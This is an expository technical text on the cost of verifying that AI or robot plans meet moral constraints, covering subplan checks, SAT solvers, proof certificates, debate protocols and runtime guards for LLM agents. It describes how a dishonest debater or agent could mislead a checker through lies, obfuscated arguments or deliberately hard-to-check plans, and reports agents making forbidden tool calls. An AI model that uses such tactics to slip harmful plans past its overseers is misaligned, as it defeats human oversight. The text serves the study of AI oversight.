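A limited test never rejects a plan that the full test would pass, because any better alternative it finds is real. But it can pass a plan whose only better alternatives are longer than the limit. In the earlier example of the cabinet with twenty switches, a test limited to fewer than 1,048,577 steps would approve the robot's plan to bring only the blanket. Approving that plan is a mistake by the utilitarian standard, though many people wouldn't call it one.

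### Skipping only a few actions

A checker can also test the do-no-harm principle only on subplans that leave out at most *k* actions. For a plan with 50 actions, a small *k* leaves far fewer subplans to test.

| Actions left out | Subplans | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| one | 50 | 0.00005 seconds |
| two | 1,225 | 0.001 seconds |
| three | 19,600 | 0.02 seconds |
| any number | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 36 years |

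This check never rejects a good plan, since a subplan that avoids the harm proves that the plan is bad. But it misses harms with several redundant causes. In the earlier example, a robot opens two valves, either of which would flood the cellar. A checker that skips one action at a time passes this plan, while one that also skips pairs rejects it. If the robot opened a third such valve, both checkers would pass the plan.

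The same thing happens with superfluous actions. In an example from Salerno and colleagues, a mechanical arm has to put block B on block A. It first picks up block C and stacks it on D. The plan would still work without these two actions, but neither can be removed alone. Without the stacking, the arm would still be holding C and couldn't pick up B, and without the pickup, it would have nothing to stack.

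The checker can catch many such cases by also simulating what happens if the plan stops after no actions, after one action, after two, and so on. For a plan with 50 actions, this adds only 50 simulations. Stopping before the first action is enough to expose the harm from the two valves. If the task has no conditional effects or exogenous events, these shortened plans catch every avoidable harm, by the argument about preconditions above, but in general they don't. The seven-action plan in the worked example about the safety barrier passes all of these tests, as well as every test that skips a single action. The harm appears only when the checker skips a pair of actions, such as V₁ and B.

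### Random samples

Instead of choosing subplans by size, a checker can draw them at random. If 3,000 independent samples all end in the same harm, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of subplans avoid it. (If the share were 0.1%, the chance of missing them every time would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.)

The do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if even one subplan avoids the harm, so a plan can be forbidden even when very few of its subplans do. Suppose a robot opens twenty valves, any of which would flood a cellar. If the checker keeps or skips each action with equal probability, only one draw in 1,048,576 skips all twenty, and 3,000 draws have a 0.3% chance of including it. The checker could do better here by first drawing how many actions to skip, then which ones. But suppose the robot also tightens twenty bolts on a flood door, and groundwater floods the cellar unless all twenty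 are tightened. The only harmless subplan then skips every valve and keeps every bolt, and the improved method finds it less than once in a trillion draws.

Sampling is more useful when the uncertainty is about what the plan's actions will do. If a robot's actions can fail, a checker can simulate the plan 3,000 times with realistic probabilities. If none of the runs causes harm, the checker can estimate that the risk is at most about 0.1%. This estimate is relevant because the robot will carry out the whole plan, not a random subplan. A 0.1% risk may still be too high, since a robot that carried out a thousand such plans a day could cause an accident every day. The estimate also depends on the simulation. If two faults tend to occur together but the simulation treats them as independent, it will almost never show the harm they cause in combination.

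### Counting too many outcomes

All these shortcuts can pass a bad plan. Other checkers use an abstraction, a simplified model that includes every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. These checkers err the other way, and may reject a good plan because of an outcome that can't happen.

We can build a faster check for the do-no-harm principle by tracking which values each variable could have if the robot had skipped some of its actions. At the start, each variable has one possible value. When an action might have an effect, the checker adds the new value and keeps the old ones, because the robot could have skipped the action. The robot can't skip an exogenous event, so if the event is certain to occur and have its effect, the new value replaces the old ones. A harm in the final state was unavoidable if its variable has no other possible value, and the plan passes if every harm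 in that state was unavoidable. The check takes one pass and never approves a plan that violates the principle.

This check can reject a permissible plan because its abstraction doesn't record which values occur together. Suppose an open fire door is a harmful fact. A robot moves a bed from the hall to the ward, then presses a button that shuts the door only if both rooms are clear. The bed is always in one of the rooms, so the door stays open whichever actions the robot skips, and the plan is permissible. But the abstraction records only that the hall might be clear and that the ward might be clear. It therefore allows for both being clear at once and the door being shut, so the checker rejects the plan.

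A utilitarian check can be cautious in the same way if it passes only plans that reach the highest conceivable total. It would approve repairing the cracked footbridge but reject pulling the lever in the trolley model, even though the bystander has no better option.

The two methods work well together because they err in opposite directions. A plan that passes the abstraction check satisfies the constraint, and a plan violates it if skipping a few actions would avoid some harm. Only the plans that neither method settles need a full search.

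### What does the exact check cost in practice?

Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, built the do-no-harm principle into a planner and timed it. The planner uses A*, a search algorithm that always continues from the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost. Benninger adds a moral penalty to the estimate:

f = g + ω · g_moral + h,

where g is the cost so far, h is the estimated remaining cost and ω is a weight. To calculate g_moral, the planner counts how many of the current harms each subplan would have avoided and takes the highest count. The penalty delays a harmful partial plan without excluding it, since a later action may undo the harm. When the search reaches the goal, the planner checks the complete plan exactly.

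The tests used a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat that the player can crush and a train that crashes if a crate is on the track. The table gives times in seconds for searches without a heuristic, meaning that h has the same value in every state except at the goal. The simple penalty counts every harm in the current state, whoever caused it.

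| Problem | Steps in the permissible plan | Ordinary A* | Full penalty | Simple penalty | No penalty, check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.571 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.001 | 4.400 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.001 | over 3,600 | 0.168 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.001 | over 3,600 | 743.72 | 851.09 |

Ordinary A* was fastest because it did not check moral constraints, and it produced plans that killed the cat or crashed the train. Two further variants also failed to solve Problem 4 within an hour. One stopped at the first avoidable harm, and the other reused results from shorter plans.

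Problem 4 is the same as Problem 3 except for a train crash at the first time step that nobody can prevent. In Problem 3, the permissible plan ends without any harm, so there is nothing to check. In Problem 4, the planner has to confirm that none of the plan's 2²² = 4,194,304 subplans avoids the crash, and checking at the end took almost 4,000 times as long as in Problem 3. Bad plans take much less time to check because the planner tests doing nothing first, which exposes most of them, so it could go through 4,674 candidates. If nearly all the time went into the last check, the planner tested about 5,000 subplans per second, and a plan with 30 actions would have taken about two and a half days.

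An abstraction like the one above should settle Problem 4 in a single pass, because the crash happens before the robot can affect it. The simple penalty would be useless for judging whether a plan is acceptable, since it counts the crash against every plan. It does no harm as a search guide, because it adds the same penalty to nearly all the partial plans and the final decision rests on the exact check.

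The result also depends on how the model describes a move. In one of Benninger's examples, a crate stands on the track from the start. The player walks two squares to the right and pushes a different crate up to the goal, and the train crashes. In the model Benninger used for the timings, each move specifies the square where it begins. If the checker skips the first step, the second becomes impossible, and the crash looks unavoidable. Benninger also wrote a model with moves such as "right" and "up". In that model, skipping the first step leaves the player one square short, below the crate on the track, and the player pushes that crate out of the train's way. The crash counts as avoidable, so the planner rejects the plan.

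This second verdict, which Benninger considers correct, seems doubtful because the player never touches the crate on the track and the train would also have crashed if the player had done nothing. The change also increased the time needed to prepare the problem for the planner from 0.07 seconds to 32.9 seconds.

### A simpler notion of harm

An ordinary planner can obey a moral constraint if the constraint is part of the planning task. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) rewrite tasks this way in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. For deontology, they delete all bad actions. For do-no-harm, they add a flag for each harmful fact. An action that produces the fact switches the flag on, and an action that removes the fact switches it off. The new goal requires that each harmful fact be false or its flag be off.

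Checking a finished plan then takes one simulation, because the definition of harm no longer involves subplans. A plan causes a harm if the harmful fact holds at the end and some action had it as an effect. The check also works when causes are redundant, since opening either of the two valves switches on the flag.

For tasks without conditional effects or exogenous events, like those in this paper, the flags provably catch every harm the original principle catches. An avoidable harm must have been absent at some point in the plan, so a later action must have produced it. But the flags raise false alarms. If a floor is wet at the start and a robot spills more water on it, the flag goes on, even though the floor would have been wet anyway.

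The flags can also miss harms caused by exogenous events. Krarup and colleagues make "one person will die" a direct effect of pulling the lever, so their planner rejects pulling it. In Lindner and colleagues' trolley model, the lever only changes position, and an event kills the man. No action has his death as an effect, so pulling the lever would pass the check. If events could also switch on flags, doing nothing would count as killing the five.

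Their method for utilitarianism doesn't save much work. It ranks the combinations of facts by total utility and runs a planner on each in turn until it finds one the agent can reach. With twenty yes/no variables, this could take over a million planner runs. Krarup and colleagues report no running times. Their experiment instead tested whether people understand the robot's reasons. Participants read the robot's explanation of its verdict on the trolley problem and predicted its verdict on the footbridge problem. Among the 245 whose answers counted, predictions differed significantly according to the principle behind the explanation. This effect of the explanations is an advantage of simple checks apart from speed.

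### Storing the answers as rules

Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, tested another way to save work. They compared three algorithms on ten simulated situations, in which the consequences of each action had a value between −40 and +40 that the algorithm didn't know in advance:

- an exhaustive algorithm tried every action and then compared all the results whenever a situation came up again;
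- a satisficing algorithm accepted the first action it found with a positive value;
- a hybrid tried every action once and then stored the best one as a rule, "in situation X, do Y".

Over 300 decisions, the hybrid reached the same best results as the exhaustive algorithm with a twentieth of the computation. The satisficing algorithm was also much faster than the exhaustive one, but its results were only acceptable.

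Each of the hybrid's rules records a calculation about consequences, even though the rules look deontological. A rule stays correct only if the same situation recurs with the same consequences, as it always did in this experiment. Long plans seldom recur exactly, so a verifier that reused old verdicts would have to decide which differences matter. It could overlook an important difference or treat a trivial one as important. The algorithms also learned by trying out actions, and Stenseke and Balkenius recommend full exploration only where no action has devastating consequences.

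### How often do hard cases occur?

Benninger's planner checks subplans one at a time, but an exact check can instead translate the question into a logical formula, with one variable for each action (kept or skipped) and others for the facts at each step. For a plan with 50 actions in a task with 100 yes/no variables, the formula has about 5,000 variables. A program called a SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a subplan that avoids the harm. When the values chosen so far lead to a contradiction, modern solvers identify which of them caused it and rule out that combination, which can eliminate billions of subplans at once.

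*Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) notes that solvers can often handle practical problems with millions of variables, but that critically hard random formulas challenge even the best solvers at much smaller sizes. According to *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026), the hardest random 3-SAT formulas typically have about 4.26 clauses per variable, the ratio at which roughly half of random formulas are satisfiable.

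The closest evidence on plans comes from Salerno and colleagues, who looked for the superfluous actions whose removal would leave a plan with the lowest total cost. This also requires searching through subsets of a plan's actions. They took 700 plans from planning competitions, many with hundreds of steps and some with almost 5,000, and allowed 30 minutes for each. Their best method with a simple heuristic solved 688 exactly. It used a polynomial-time test that proved, on average, that over 86% of a plan's actions were indispensable. The test made the method about three times as fast, but the method solved 683 plans even without it.

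This is encouraging, but the plans had no conditional effects or exogenous events, the features that make the do-no-harm principle hard to check. How the problem is translated also matters. An older method that turns it into a logical formula solved 687 of the same plans. When Salerno and colleagues changed one set of plans so that a vehicle had to refuel after every move, the older method ran out of memory on all of them, while the new one solved them all.

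Solvers still fail on many problems that people select for their difficulty. *SAT-ACT* (2026) compares two versions of a leading solver on 1,200 problems from the 2023 to 2025 SAT competitions, and 411 remained unsolved by either version after 5,000 seconds. More hardware helps only a little. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner among solvers running on one processor core solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each. The winner with 800 cores solved 301 within 200 seconds each, using up to 32 times as much processor time. Better algorithms also help, and AI systems now write some of them. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), solvers developed by an AI system beat the winners of the 2025 competition on that year's problems.

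Somebody could also deliberately construct plans that are unusually slow to check. In *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026), a guided search produced a small formula that took even the fastest of three solvers 12 seconds, 26 times as long as the hardest formula a random search found with the same budget. Any such formula can be turned into a plan, as in the proof about the safety barrier. A verifier with a time limit therefore needs a policy for plans it can't finish checking. Rejecting them would cause more false alarms, and passing them would let people get a harmful plan approved by making it hard enough to check.

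## Can the agent be made to prove that its plan is permissible?

A planner has usually explored many alternatives before it settles on a plan, so we could require it to supply a proof that the plan is permissible. The checker would then only have to verify the proof, instead of doing all the work itself as we have assumed so far. This works for many plans, but under the harder constraints, some permissible plans probably have no short proof. For those plans, the checker has to question the planner or have another agent challenge it.

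### Proving harm and proving its absence

If a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle, the list of actions to skip serves as a short proof of the violation. For permissible plans, Lindner and colleagues' theorem implies that no format can give every one a short proof that a computer can check quickly, unless NP equals co-NP. Such a format would put a co-NP-complete problem in NP, and therefore every other problem in co-NP as well.

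The short evidence therefore counts against the plan, and the agent that proposed the plan has little reason to look for it. Under the utilitarian principle, even this evidence can be too long to write down, because a better plan may take exponentially many steps.

### Certificates that a goal is out of reach

Planning researchers face the same problem when a planner reports that a task has no solution, because the report could be the result of a bug. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, make the planner back up its report with a set of states S that meets three conditions:

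- S contains the initial state;
- S contains no goal state;
- every action that is possible in a state in S leads to a state in S.

The agent starts inside S and can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal. Every unsolvable task has such a set, because the set of all reachable states meets the conditions. S may also include unreachable states, which often makes it much easier to describe.

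Suppose the robot brings the patient only a blanket, and the key to the medicine cabinet is locked inside the cabinet. Let S be all the states in which the cabinet is locked, the key is inside it and the patient has no medicine. Opening the cabinet requires the key, taking the key or the medicine requires an open cabinet, and no other action affects any of them, so no action leads out of S. The checker can confirm this by going through the actions once. The hospital may have twenty doors, which can be open or shut in over a million combinations, but the certificate doesn't include them.

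This certificate also settles the utilitarian question, because the robot could only have reached a higher total by bringing the medicine. In general, a planner can certify that its plan is optimal by treating every final state with a higher total as a goal and proving that the agent can't reach any of them. If there are exogenous events, the states must also record the time. In the trolley model, S could contain the states where the tram is at the start at time 0, those where it is on one of the two tracks at time 1, and those where somebody is dead at time 2 or later. Neither pulling the lever nor doing nothing leads out of this set, so nobody could have saved all six people.

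Certificates can also help with the do-no-harm principle. In the earlier example, the fire door shuts only if the hall and the ward are both clear, which never happens because a bed is always in one of them. The abstraction check rejected the robot's permissible plan because the abstraction did not preserve this fact. The planner can supply it in a certificate: "the hall or the ward is occupied, and the door is open". This statement is true at the start and stays true whether the robot takes or skips each action, so no subplan shuts the door.

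### When certificates become large

A certificate has to describe its set of states in some format. If the format allows any logical formula, checking the third condition can be co-NP-hard. Eriksson and colleagues therefore use restricted formats, such as formulas whose clauses have at most two parts, like the one about the bed. Checking then takes time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate.

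The certificate may still be huge. A list of pairs of facts that can't both be true is compact as a formula with two-part clauses, but it can become enormous as a single decision diagram, a branching chart that tests one variable at a time. Changing the format solves only some of these cases, because no format can keep every certificate short unless NP equals PSPACE.

Eriksson and colleagues tested their certificates on 702 unsolvable tasks. With the better of two search heuristics, an ordinary planner proved 223 of them unsolvable within 30 minutes each. The version that also wrote certificates proved 191 unsolvable, and a separate checker confirmed 155 of those within four hours each.

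Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, certify that no cheaper plan reaches the goal. Their certificates describe pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it, and the proofs consist of inequalities about yes/no variables. The checker only has to confirm simple steps, such as adding two inequalities or dividing one by a whole number and rounding. The same kind of reasoning suits utilitarian totals, which are also weighted sums of facts. For example, suppose a robot has three leaking taps to close, and let x, y and z be 1 for each tap that it closes and 0 otherwise. If it has no time to close any two of them, then

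x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1.

Adding these gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding down gives x + y + z ≤ 1, so no plan closes more than one tap.

### A checker that is itself proved correct

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, built a checker for temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap, and proved most of it correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. Their system translates the planning task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. An unverified program then searches the network and produces a certificate, which a verified program checks. A bug in the search can cause the system to give no answer, but it can't cause a false report that a task is unsolvable.

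In tests, the system proved 75 of 397 tasks unsolvable, while the most successful unverified method proved 146. One group of tasks involves mending fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. In one of them, there are three fuses but only one match, which burns for five seconds, and each fuse takes two seconds to mend. The task is impossible because a match gives enough light to mend only two fuses. The same one-line argument works for any number of fuses, yet none of the six methods proved more than three of the group's nine tasks unsolvable. An agent may therefore be unable to prove that its plan is permissible even when a short proof exists.

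Users of the system still have to trust Isabelle's core, the compiler, the hardware and two unverified programs that read and prepare the task, but not whoever wrote the proof. AI models wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the system to numerical quantities, and Isabelle checked their proofs like any others. People still have to check that the right theorem was proved.

### Questioning a single prover

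A checker that can ask questions can verify far more than one that only reads a proof. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power, and chooses some of its questions at random. An honest prover must convince the checker of a true claim with probability at least ⅔, and no prover may convince it of a false claim with probability above ⅓. Repeating the exchange can make the probability of error arbitrarily small.

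Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed how a prover can convince a checker of the number of solutions to a problem. Soon afterwards, Adi Shamir proved that the class of problems with interactive proofs, IP, is exactly PSPACE, a theorem he published in 1992. Checking whether a plan meets the utilitarian principle is in PSPACE, so a weak checker can verify that a plan meets it if the prover is strong enough.

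The counting method shows how questions can expose a lie. Suppose a plan has two actions, and skipping either one avoids a harm. Let x be 1 if the first action is skipped and 0 if it is kept, and define y the same way for the second. Then x + y − xy is 1 for each subplan that avoids the harm and 0 for the one that doesn't, so the values for the four subplans add up to 3. A dishonest agent claims that the sum is 0.

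The checker first asks for the sum over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true answer is x + 1, which is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, for a total of 3. The agent needs a formula that gives a total of 0, so it answers with the constant 0. The checker then picks a random number for x, say 5. The true formula gives 6 and the false one gives 0. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the formulas were very unlikely to agree at a random x.

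The agent now has to defend the claim that 5 + y − 5y, summed over y = 0 and y = 1, is 0. It says that the expression equals 1 − 2y, which does add up to 0. The checker picks y = 7 and works out the original expression itself. The result is −23, but the agent's formula gives −13, which exposes the lie. (The full method uses remainders after division by a large prime, so that the numbers stay small.)

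With n variables, the conversation takes n rounds, and the checker never goes through the subplans. The agent can't write down its answers in advance because it doesn't know which numbers the checker will pick, so a conversation can succeed where a short written proof may not exist. But an honest agent may have to add up exponentially many values to answer the first question, so the method shifts the work to the agent without reducing it.

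### Debate between two agents

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human decides who wins. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. For the do-no-harm principle, a very short debate is enough. A critic names the actions to skip, and the judge runs two simulations of the plan, one with those actions and one without.

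Debate can also settle questions about plans that are too long to read. Suppose an agent defends bringing only the blanket, and the cabinet opens when all twenty switches in the earlier binary counter are on. A critic claims that the robot could turn them all on in 1,048,575 steps, but states only which switches would be on halfway through. The defender picks the half it disputes, the critic states which switches would be on in the middle of that half, and they repeat this until one step is left, which takes at most twenty rounds. The judge then checks whether a single action makes that change. If one of the switches is broken, the whole sequence is impossible, so at least one half is impossible whatever midpoint the critic states. A defender that always picks an impossible half will win.

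Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE problem in this way, if the debate can have polynomially many steps and both sides play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that requires the judge to read very little of the debate. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to one alleged error. For a computation built from 1,048,576 simple logic gates, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed gate, and three for its output and two inputs.

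### How much work does the honest side have to do?

These two results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the cabinet debate, an honest defender has to know which half of the sequence is impossible, and finding that out may be as hard as planning.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits both debaters to polynomial time. It proves that, under suitable assumptions, they can convince a judge of the result of any polynomial-time computation that relies on human judgements, while the judge consults a human only a constant number of times. Checking a plan might require thousands of judgements about whether something counts as harm, and with a debate, a human could make only the few that are disputed. This works only if the debaters can write out all their reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops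 similar protocols with a single prover instead of two debaters.

These protocols can reduce how much people have to check, but they can't make the do-no-harm check fast for every plan unless P equals NP. If honest debaters could always win in polynomial time, we could run one for each side on the same computer, along with the judge, and see who won. That would solve a co-NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

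Writing out all the reasoning takes a lot of work, so it would be better to break a claim into parts and examine only the disputed ones. But a dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into parts that nobody can answer. For example, a fast test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A debater who claims the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments.

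*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover still breaks its claim into parts, but the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If one of 100 parts is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each part a 99% chance of being true, and the prover gains almost nothing by challenging any of these estimates.

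An honest prover can be sure of winning under two main assumptions. It must be able to answer every part of its argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, for some small number ρ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do is stable, with ρ = 4. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.)

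Long proofs are much less stable, because one false step ruins them. If the prover repeatedly halves a proof of about a million steps, ρ is 2 and the splitting takes twenty rounds. The theorem then guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/2²¹, less than a millionth, which is far too weak a signal for training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to machine-checked proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A single exception refutes a claim that no subplan avoids a harm, so that claim belongs with the mathematical ones. The theorem also applies only to questions where both "yes" and "no" have proofs that can be checked quickly with access to human judgement, and there may be no such proof that a plan is permissible.

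The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, even correct ones. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover with somewhat more computation, but only on average over many questions. The theorem therefore supports training agents through debate more than it supports relying on a single debate about one plan.

### What the judge has to get right

All these proofs apply only to the agreed model. If the modeller forgot that the hospital has a spare key, the certificate for the locked cabinet is still valid, even though the robot could have used the key to bring the medicine.

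A program that simulates a planning task judges exactly as the theorems assume, but a person deciding whether a plan humiliates someone may not. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie has to be tested in each setting. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels.

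Results with more capable judges vary. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) controlled for judges' beliefs before each debate. Debate helped human judges, but its effects on weaker language models were mixed. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The two models were about equally accurate before the debates, so a judge's initial accuracy is a poor guide to whether debate will improve it.

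## What do these results mean for overseeing long-running AI agents?

The theorems assume that the checker has a model of the actions and their effects, moral values for facts and actions, a stated goal, and a plan that stays fixed. The AI agents that companies use in 2026 rarely come with all of this. Most of them run on a language model, which chooses a tool call (a command to another program), reads the result and chooses the next call, often for hours. A checker can still apply some moral rules exactly because they concern only the tool calls, but other rules require information that nobody has.

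Suppose a company gives an agent one day to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The old server shuts down for good at midnight, and customers keep placing orders in the meantime. The company sets three rules.

| Rule | What a checker needs | Difficulty with a complete model and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete unbacked data | the log of tool calls | P |
| Cause no avoidable loss to users | runs without some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
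| Choose the best option overall | a search through everything the agent could have done | PSPACE-complete |

### What is missing?

The company's model of the actions is incomplete. The database manual specifies what a delete command does, but the agent might also run an employee's old cleanup script, and nobody has documented which tables that script empties. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, considers it impractical at present to verify a whole system in advance if it contains a large language model, and recommends runtime checks as a complement.

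The company also lacks the moral values that Lindner and colleagues' method requires, a number for every fact. It would agree that losing an order is bad, but it has probably never decided how bad a lost shopping basket is compared with a minute of downtime. Its rule about loss doesn't define "loss" either.

The agent's stated goal is to move the records by midnight, but the instruction doesn't show whether the agent is also pursuing something else. The agent follows a strategy rather than a fixed plan, since it tries another way if a copying step fails. The polynomial-time results for strategies apply when somebody has written the strategy out as a list of states, but a language model's strategy is implicit in billions of numbers. The log is the only exact record the checker receives, and it isn't a complete plan until the work is over.

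### The backup rule

The backup rule translates directly into LTLf: always (if the agent deletes a table, the table has a backup). A program can evaluate this in one pass over the log or, more usefully, check each deletion before it happens.

The log alone can be misleading, however. Suppose the agent backs up the orders at 09:00 and deletes the old table at 11:00. The log shows a backup before the deletion, but the company loses two hours of new orders. The rule should require a backup made since the last change. Customers' changes don't appear in the agent's log, so the checker has to query the database for them.

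*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests gates of this kind. Before an agent changes a database, the gate checks the proposed call and the current data, and blocks the call if it would break a policy. Without gates, many tools carry out any well-formed command, even one that cancels a booking the policy protects, and report no error. These silent violations made up 78% of the observed failures of one low-cost agent. The gates added little where the tools already enforced their own conditions, and they can't ensure that the agent completes its task.

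A gate also checks only the commands that somebody thought to connect to it. If the agent sets a table's storage period to zero days, the database itself deletes the data, and no delete command reaches the gate.

### The loss rule

A checker can tell whether a loss was avoidable only by knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent is moving data to a new database that has no column for customers' saved settings. The agent removes that column from the old database and copies the rest, and the next morning customers find their settings gone.

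The checker can replay the log on a copy of the system, leaving out the step that removed the column. The copying step then fails because the two databases don't match, the old server shuts down at midnight, and customers still have no settings in the morning. Doing nothing leads to the same result. No subplan saves the settings, so the agent satisfies the do-no-harm principle.

But an agent whose copying step failed wouldn't carry on with the rest of the logged actions. It would probably read the error message, add the missing column to the new database and try again, and the settings would survive. The checker has to rerun the agent, instead of replaying its log, to discover this. The result fits the ordinary meaning of "avoidable" better but is harder to get. A language model may respond differently each time, so the checker needs more than one rerun, and the copy of the system needs simulated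 customers who behave like the real ones.

The number of runs is also a problem. If the log has 400 actions and each run takes a day, skipping each action in turn takes 400 machine-days. Skipping each pair of actions in turn takes 79,800 machine-days, or more than 218 years on one machine. A company could rent 400 machines for a day, but it is unlikely to do so for every migration.

### The best-option rule

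An agent could move forty database tables in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ different orders. The best option may not be among them, because the agent could also ask the owner of the old server for another week, which would not appear in any list of database commands.

As with the cracked footbridge, the check is easy if the agent reaches the best conceivable outcome, here a migration that finishes on time with no losses and no downtime. Otherwise, the company could replace the rule with a weaker one that requires the agent to propose at least three plans, estimate the losses and downtime of each, and carry out the best one. A program can check the agent's choice in one pass through the list, but not whether the estimates are right or whether the list leaves out a better plan.

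### How well do existing checkers work?

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response. For the migration, the event would be a delete command, the condition would be that no current backup exists, and the response could be to stop the agent or ask a person.

In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. Handwritten rules flagged 333, and people who inspected those let 58 through as harmless. In another test, the rules prevented every hazardous action by a household robot, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. These are good results, but the researchers wrote the rules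 for the same kinds of risk they tested, so the experiments are weak evidence about hazards nobody anticipated.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents and write them in temporal logic. When an agent acts, the system selects the relevant rules, uses models and other tools to decide which facts are true, and evaluates the formulas. Some of the extracted rules may be wrong, so the system gives each rule a learned weight instead of treating it as absolute.

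On about 3,000 recorded runs from six web environments, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules and raised false alarms on 4.8% of the safe runs. It took 31 to 34 seconds per run. GPT-4o, given the policy and asked directly about violations, took under seven seconds but identified only 31.5% of the violated rules.

Chen and colleagues also let ShieldAgent advise an agent while it worked. On the software platform GitLab, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, but almost half still broke a rule.

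Telling a recent model the rules also helps a great deal. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in over 98% of threat episodes when it wasn't given the policy, and in 13% to 15% when it was. A separate model trained as a guard reduced the rate to about 8%.

### What does a proof about a rule cover?

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proves that the checking program is correct. A language model turns a request such as the backup rule into a short program and a set of formal conditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the program, and passes it to a verifier, which tries to prove that the program ends with the required result whenever the starting conditions hold. If the proof fails, the model revises its work and tries again.

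For the backup rule, the proof could show that the program refuses every deletion when the last backup is older than the last change. Errors can still enter in two places. First, a language model also wrote the conditions, so the proof could be valid for the wrong rule. Second, a language model supplies the program's inputs at runtime, because the agent's data may be unstructured. If the model misreads the date of the backup, the program approves a deletion that the rule forbids, even though the proof is valid.

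### Turning written rules into logic

Language models translate short, regular sentences into temporal logic well. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that 94.5% to 96.7% of formulas exactly matched the reference on three academic benchmarks, but notes that industrial requirements are more complex. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models reached or approached perfect scores on most requirements after seeing a handful of examples, but kept failing on a few. The structure of a requirement mattered more than its rated difficulty, and every model got a perfect score on one that people had rated as hard.

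The models did best when a requirement named a trigger, a response and a period of time. The backup rule has this form, but "unbacked" is ambiguous. It could mean that no backup exists or that the latest version has none. *LTLGuard* (2026), which tests small language models, lists similarly ambiguous requirements that the models translated into a different formula from the expected one. No translator can handle the loss rule, because LTLf can't express what would have happened otherwise. Even some rules about the log can't be expressed. According to *SoK*, simple temporal logic can require an alarm within a set number of steps, but it can't limit a rate, such as the share of false alarms over the past hour.

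Translated rules can also fail by stopping the agent from working. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into gates and checks each candidate rule against the list of available tools. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates from an airline's policy and 13% from a retailer's. Some rules blocked the tool that would have satisfied them. In the migration, the rule "don't touch a table that has no backup" would have this effect if it also blocked the backup command.

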